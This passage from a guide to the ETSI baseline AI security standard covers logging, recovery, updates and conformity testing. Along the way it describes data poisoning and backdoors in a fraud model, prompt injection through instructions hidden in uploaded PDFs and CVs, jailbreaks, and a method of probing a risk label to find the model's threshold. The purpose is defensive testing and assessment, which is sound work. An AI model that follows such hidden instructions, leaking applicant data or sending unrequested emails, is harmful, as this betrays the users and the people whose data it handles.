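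A cheaper precaution is to run the old model alongside the new one and have staff review payments that only the old model flags. This would catch payments that exploit a backdoor in the new model, if the old model recognises them as fraud. It would also bring back many of the false positives the vendor wanted to avoid, so the vendor might limit the review to large payments and a random sample of the rest.

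ETSI's steps produce a documented decision and limit early damage, but they would probably miss a well-made backdoor. Since fraudsters have an obvious reason to plant one, a documented model with slightly more false positives is the safer choice.

### Logs, privacy and drift

System Operators shall log system and user actions (5.4.2-1). For the chatbot, ETSI recommends recording timestamps, session numbers and response times, and omitting the full text of prompts and answers unless it is anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. Operators shall tell End-users how the system uses, stores and gives access to their data (5.3.1-1). For the chatbot, this includes how it logs their conversations.

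The advice protects privacy, but it makes prompt injection hard to investigate, because the attack is in the text. Timestamps may show that something odd happened at 14:05, but not what the attacker wrote. An organisation could keep the full text only of conversations that trigger an alert, delete it after a short period and let few people read it. For chatbots that look up documents, ETSI recommends logging document numbers (5.1.2-3), which helps investigators find a file with hidden instructions without needing a record of every conversation.

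How long an organisation keeps its logs should depend on how late it may hear of an attack. In the entry on recovery, ETSI imagines authorities reporting that someone has misused a chatbot for misinformation for the past six months. A year of logs would cover the whole period, but an organisation that kept only six months would be losing the earliest evidence as the investigation began.

Drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives or in how well the model handles it. For instance, if fraudsters start hiding their location with VPNs, location becomes a poorer clue to fraud. In ETSI's example, the fraud detection company runs statistical tests on its transactions and monitors how much weight the model gives to each feature. A sudden drop in location's weight could mean drift or tampering.

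ETSI writes that the chatbot has no drift detection because user prompts do not train the model. This is too lax, because Provision 5.4.2-4 recommends watching for any change in behaviour that could affect security, and the outside provider may change its model at any time. Running the same test questions every week would take little effort and reveal many such changes.

### Incidents and recovery

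Developers and System Operators shall create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). The ability to restore a known good state is only a "should" (5.2.1-3.1), although a recovery plan is of little use without it.

In ETSI's chatbot plan, if the LLM provider fails, the app switches to a second provider that the team has already connected, or to a local model. If neither is available, it answers with prepared messages. The team can test these fallbacks by blocking the provider's API for an hour.

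At the fraud detection company, the team responds to the 20% spike by isolating recent training data. It finds skewed entries, returns to an earlier model and adds stricter data checks. Staff can process cases manually in the meantime.

ETSI tells the company to back up its latest clean dataset and model, but the company may not know which ones are clean. The baseline standard warns that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all" (5.2.4-2). By then, several backups may contain the same poisoned data. The company therefore also needs to keep older versions, and use its source records to find the last one made before the bad data arrived. That model may be too old to recognise current fraud. ETSI accepts that an organisation sometimes cannot restore a good state and will have to train a new model.

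Recovery is harder for the open-access team. ETSI advises it to roll back and release a new version, but this does not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those copies keep working, and the team may not know who has them. The team can publish the hash of the withdrawn version so users can recognise it, and post a warning on the hub and mailing list. The standard recommends that contracts with End-users cover support during incidents (5.3.1-3), but someone who downloaded a free model may have no contract beyond its licence.

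### Updates and systems that cannot be patched

Developers shall provide security updates where possible, and System Operators shall deliver them to End-users (5.4.1-1). System Operators shall also tell End-users before they update a model (5.2.3-4). ETSI gives the example of a month's notice, which lets customers test a planned upgrade against their own cases but is too long for an urgent fix, because attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

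The provision requires notice before the update but doesn't say how long before, so an operator can promise a month for planned changes and reserve the right to act immediately in an emergency. The operator must explain security updates clearly in both cases (5.3.1-2.2). In one of ETSI's examples, the operator of a recruitment chatbot tells staff that the chatbot now accepts only PDFs, because Word documents allowed certain attacks. A major update also calls for new security tests (5.4.1-2).

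Some systems can't take updates. ETSI gives the example of an old version of the fraud model that runs on outdated software and has custom rules for one market. Under 5.4.1-1.1, the company shall have a contingency plan. In the example, it isolates the system from the rest of its network, installs intrusion detection and increases monitoring.

These compensating controls reduce the risk from the outdated software but do much less about an outdated model, because a fraudster who has learned to fool the model sends payments through the normal route. The company needs a control on the model's decisions, such as manual review of payments above a certain amount. It should also set a date for replacing the system, or the temporary arrangement may become permanent.

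### Disposal

An organisation that transfers a model or training data to someone else shall involve the Data Custodian and securely dispose of the assets (5.5.1-1). An organisation that retires a system shall involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the applicable data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). ETSI's examples go slightly further. In them, the Data Custodian approves each transfer or deletion before it happens, and an assessor can easily check a signed approval.

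For the chatbot, the deletion covers conversation logs, prompts, settings and any fine-tuning data held by the LLM provider. Deleting the fine-tuning data depends on the provider, so the customer should agree on it in the contract at the start. The inventory from 5.2.1-1 also helps if it lists backups, because data deleted from the live database can remain in them.

Deleting data can conflict with duties to keep it. In ETSI's example, the fraud detection company deletes all historical transaction data when it retires the system, but financial rules may require it to keep some records for years. The Data Custodian has to identify the records the company must keep by law, have the rest deleted, and set a date for deleting the records it kept.

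When the open-access team stops development, ETSI tells it to delete its training and test data, intermediate versions and unreleased models, but the released model stays in circulation. If someone later reports that a public dataset was poisoned, users will want to know whether the model was trained on it. To help answer that, the team can keep its list of sources and collection times after deleting the data. The list takes up little space and contains no personal data if the source addresses identify nobody.

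## Testing the system and showing that provisions are met

Principle 9 requires Developers to test security before release (5.2.5-1) and System Operators to test it before deployment, with the Developers' support (5.2.5-2). Its other four provisions are recommendations.

### What each organisation tests

ETSI advises using the threat model to choose tests. This keeps the tests relevant, but a threat that nobody thought of will be missing from both the model and the tests.

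Most of the tests involve people acting as attackers. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system. In red teaming, as the guide uses the term, they try to make the model misbehave, for example by making it ignore its safety rules (a jailbreak). An evasion attack alters an input, such as a payment, so that the model misjudges it. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of common flaws that testers can work through.

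| Scenario | Before release | Independent testers | Checks on outputs | After a major update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | OWASP's top ten for LLM applications, especially hidden instructions in PDFs, and ordinary software flaws | Accredited penetration testers | Answers that reveal prompts or settings | Automated tests of the guardrails |
| Fraud detection | Evasion attacks, and flaws in the application and API | The same, with attacks on classifiers added | Patterns that reveal which features matter most | Tests against altered transactions |
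| LLM Platform | Jailbreaks, copying of the model, memorised data, bias | Penetration testers and a reputable red team | Memorised training data, hints about the weights | Penetration tests and red teaming |
| Open-access | As for the platform, with a published summary | Volunteers, and paid experts if affordable | As for the platform, with volunteers' help | Red teaming by volunteers |

In ETSI TR 104 128's chatbot example, the organisation adds LLM attacks to its annual penetration test. It also runs automated tests during development, and these matter more because an LLM provider may release several models in a year.

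Volunteer testers are a sensible choice for a small team, but they are likely to try jailbreaks, because those are fun, and to skip access controls. The team can give them a list of threats to cover and test the rest itself.

Independent testers should have skills relevant to the AI system (5.2.5-2.1). ETSI lists CHECK, the NCSC's penetration testing scheme, as further reading. Experience of testing networks doesn't show that someone can attack an LLM, so a buyer should ask to see an anonymised report from an earlier AI test.

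### Sharing results and checking outputs

Developers should share their findings with System Operators (5.2.5-3). In ETSI's example, the fraud model catches fewer evasion attacks when the payment goes to a vendor the customer has used before. A bank that knows this can add a check on large payments to familiar vendors. Fraudsters could also use this information, so the developer should send it to operators in confidence.

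Developers should also check that outputs do not let users work out non-public details of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4). ETSI suggests that the fraud detection company replace exact results with risk levels, such as low, medium and high. This slows an attacker only a little. If the label changes at some amount between €0 and €1,000, an attacker who varies only the amount of the payment and halves the range each time can find the threshold to within €1 in ten attempts. The company still needs to look for runs of similar payments.

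Vaguer outputs also conflict with 5.1.4-2, which recommends making outputs easy for people to assess. A reviewer who sees only "high" has little basis for assessing the result. The company could add a short reason, such as "unusual location", without showing how much weight the model gives it.

The last recommendation is to check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1). ETSI's examples are all controls, such as guardrails and limits on who can edit the inputs. The provision is about evaluation, so an organisation that adopts these controls still has to test whether they work.

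### Testing again after an update

Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests (5.4.1-2). ETSI does not define "major". An organisation could decide in advance that the word covers a new underlying model, new training data, a new type of input or a new permission.

Although this is only a "should", two requirements make retesting largely mandatory. The testing requirement in Provision 5.2.5-1 covers everything a Developer releases, including updates. Under 5.2.3-3, any Developer or System Operator who plans to use a released model shall evaluate it again. For the chatbot, ETSI allows the organisation to consult other people's evaluations of the LLM instead of running its own. Those evaluations won't cover the chatbot's system prompt, documents or connections, so the organisation should test these itself.

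Sometimes the tests need updating too. In ETSI's fraud example, a change in money-laundering law makes some previously normal payments suspicious. The model hasn't changed, but some of the answers marked correct in the old test set are now wrong.

### The missing assessment method

ETSI excludes how to verify conformity from the guide's scope, but says the guide can help with writing test scenarios and a test plan. Sotiropoulos explains in the UK guide that this is because standards bodies have a separate process for writing a conformity assessment specification, and the assurance and certification sector also has a key role.

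That specification is ETSI TS 104 216. ETSI writes in the European Standard that it "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems" against the provisions, but the specification was not yet finished. A month later, in January 2026, techUK's article on WiredGov described it as "currently in development", and AI CERTs, a certification vendor, also describes it as a draft.

Neither the European Standard nor ETSI's announcement of it explains how an assessor will judge a provision or what evidence will be enough. Anyone planning an assessment should check ETSI's catalogue for a final specification that does. Until there is one, the assessor and the organisation being assessed need to agree on a method in writing before they start. TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) mentions in a report on a testing conference, is a different specification that covers continuous auditing.

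The method matters because the provisions vary in how easy they are to check. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post for the British department behind the UK Code, Hall describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable". This is true of some provisions. An assessor can simply check whether a Developer has published hashes for its model files (5.2.4-1.2). Assessing an incident plan (5.2.2-5) takes more judgement, but the assessor can ask when the organisation last tested it. Provision 5.1.2-2, however, requires systems to be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying which attacks or how often the system may fail, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same chatbot.

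### A test for uploaded PDFs

Three of the guide's chatbot entries deal with uploaded files: the warning to operators about hidden instructions in PDFs (5.1.3-2), a test of PDF uploads (5.2.5-1) and the notice to staff about the hiring chatbot's security patch (5.3.1-2.2).

The patch blocks Word documents but still allows PDFs, so it does not address the threat the testers were looking for. An assessor who sees a threat, a test and a notice to users could easily miss this. Switching off the email function, which ETSI also mentions under 5.3.1-2.2, is more relevant.

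The following example test does not come from the guide. Suppose a company's chatbot summarises job applicants' CVs and can send emails.

1. Define failure before starting. Here, the chatbot fails if it follows a hidden instruction, for example by inventing a qualification, revealing another applicant's details or trying to send an email that no member of staff requested.
2. Take 200 ordinary CVs and make a copy of each with a hidden instruction. Vary the wording, the aim and the hiding place, such as white text, a comment or words inside an image.
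3. Upload both versions to the system that will go live, with the same prompt and permissions but with a test mailbox. Compare the summaries. An LLM's wording varies from run to run, so someone has to read the differences.
4. Record each file, the versions of the model and system prompt, the output and any attempted action.
5. Fix the failures, run the whole set again and keep it for the next major update.

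If none of the 200 altered CVs causes a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate for attacks of this kind is below about 1.5%. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of 200 passes would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 altered CVs without a failure.

Attackers can repeat an attack that works only 1.5% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

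The calculation also assumes that the 200 attacks are independent. If the tester wrote ten instructions and pasted each into 20 CVs, the effective sample size is closer to ten, and the limit rises to about 26%. The result does not apply to new kinds of attack, such as instructions hidden somewhere the tester did not think of.

No set of test documents can rule out prompt injection, so the company should also test what happens when an attack succeeds. A tester can bypass the model, send the commands a hijacked chatbot might send, such as an instruction to email one applicant's CV to another, and check that the permission system refuses them. The result for each command is definite and does not depend on how the attacker fooled the model. I would give this test more weight than the one with the 200 CVs.

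### Records to ask for

The guide has no list of evidence for assessors. The table below suggests some records for the provisions where a document alone proves least.

| Provision | Record | Sign of compliance on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1, threat model | Dated versions with a list of changes | No changes since launch, although the system has new functions |
| 5.1.4-3, human oversight | How often reviewers reject outputs, and how long they take | Reviewers approve everything within seconds |
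| 5.2.2-5, incident plan | Notes from the last exercise | The plan names people who have left |
| 5.2.5-1, testing before release | Test plan, results and the version tested | The live version is newer than the tested one |
| 5.2.5-2, operator's tests | Results from the operator's own set-up | A copy of the Developer's report |
| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers | Contract, scope and full report | The scope covers the website but not the model |
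| 5.2.5-3, shared findings | The report operators received, with its date | A summary that omits unresolved problems |
| 5.4.1-2, major updates | Results from before and after the update | One set of results, from before the update |

A good way to start is to pick one recent release and follow a single threat through the records. The threat model should come first, then the test, the fix, the repeat test and the notice to users. If all the documents date from the week before the assessment, someone probably wrote them for the assessor.

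An assessor should also be suspicious of a long test history with no failures. Weak tests are a likelier explanation than a flawless system.

### What a supplier's claim is worth

Besides the due diligence on providers under 5.1.2-7, System Operators should get assurance that outside parties responsible for security risks can handle them (5.1.3-3). For the small open-access team, ETSI suggests requesting a simple self-assessment checklist. This is realistic, but a supplier can tick every box with little effort. The team could ask for one piece of evidence, such as the summary of the latest security test, for each of the three or four answers it cares about most.

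There does not yet seem to be a certificate for the baseline standard. Hall lists conformity assessment among the measures that could help adoption, and suggests that organisations refer to the standard in procurement and supplier requirements. A buyer can therefore require a supplier by contract to meet the standard, without waiting for a certification scheme.

Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI, the British national standards body, launched assurance schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, LLM performance and product risk management. A supplier may well present a certificate from one of these schemes as proof of security. A certificate for LLM performance does not show that the supplier meets the baseline standard unless the certificate's stated scope includes the standard's provisions.

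For now, buyers should expect suppliers to write their own compliance claims. A useful claim gives the edition of the standard, the system and its version, the supplier's role, which recommendations the supplier skipped and why, and who checked the rest. "Our AI complies with EN 304 223" names the standard but gives none of these details.

Even if an LLM provider meets every requirement for Developers, the company that builds a chatbot on the model still has to limit the chatbot's permissions and test it before deployment, because the provider's claim doesn't cover those steps.

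A well-supported claim does not mean that a system is safe from attack. The European Standard states in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls. Buyers should rely on this more cautious statement than on the committee chair's comment, in ETSI's announcement of the standard, that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design.

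### The EU AI Act

Following EN 304 223 does not appear to give a company any legal advantage under the EU AI Act. For that, the standard would have to be harmonised, meaning that the European Commission had requested it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that companies following a harmonised standard meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

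EN 304 223 looks like an ordinary European Standard rather than a harmonised one. It lists the Act only as optional reading, and it lacks the annex matching provisions to articles that a harmonised standard normally has. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue doesn't link it to any EU law either.

A standard can be aligned with the EU AI Act and still give no presumption of conformity with it. The confusion is understandable, because the British government had the Act in mind. The NCSC's 2025 slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, show that officials planned to research gaps and mappings and to consult other standards bodies on upgrading the specification to a European Standard "to ensure alignment of the EU AI Act". ETSI had a similar project, TR 104 065, which Cadzow describes as comparing the Act's standardisation needs with ETSI's work plan.

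Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing a separate standard for the cyber security part, under the draft number prEN 18282. Companies that need a presumption of conformity should follow that draft and check whether the Official Journal lists the final version.

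The Act treats the guide's scenarios differently. It lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so the company with the hiring chatbot probably has to meet Article 15. But the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

Work on the baseline standard is still useful preparation for the EU AI Act. Article 15 of the Act and the guide both cover data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, so a company can reuse its threat models and test results. It should also check its legal role. ETSI notes that Developers can be "providers" under the Act, and that System Operators, normally "deployers", can become providers if they change the system.

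### Outside assessments

Published reviews are favourable and mostly cover the British documents. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the UK guide "a very positive step" in *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025). The firm reviewed the text with its experts and an in-house AI tool ten days after publication, too early to see how the guide worked in practice.

After a workshop on the UK Code, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote in *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* that consultation responses broadly supported the draft Code, but many organisations already using AI reported minimal awareness of its specific security risks. Many also lack the technical skills to assess those risks.

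The guide raises awareness by describing the threats in plain terms, but it does less to build skills, because an organisation that can't assess its own risks will also struggle to choose tests or judge a tester's report. Hall does not mention the criticism, but promises training, workshops and mappings to help organisations use the standard.

The Center also warns that risk assessments from even a year ago may be outdated. An assessor in December 2026 should therefore ask when the organisation last revised its threat model. If the organisation copied its list of threats from the May 2025 guide and has not reviewed it since, the list is 19 months old.
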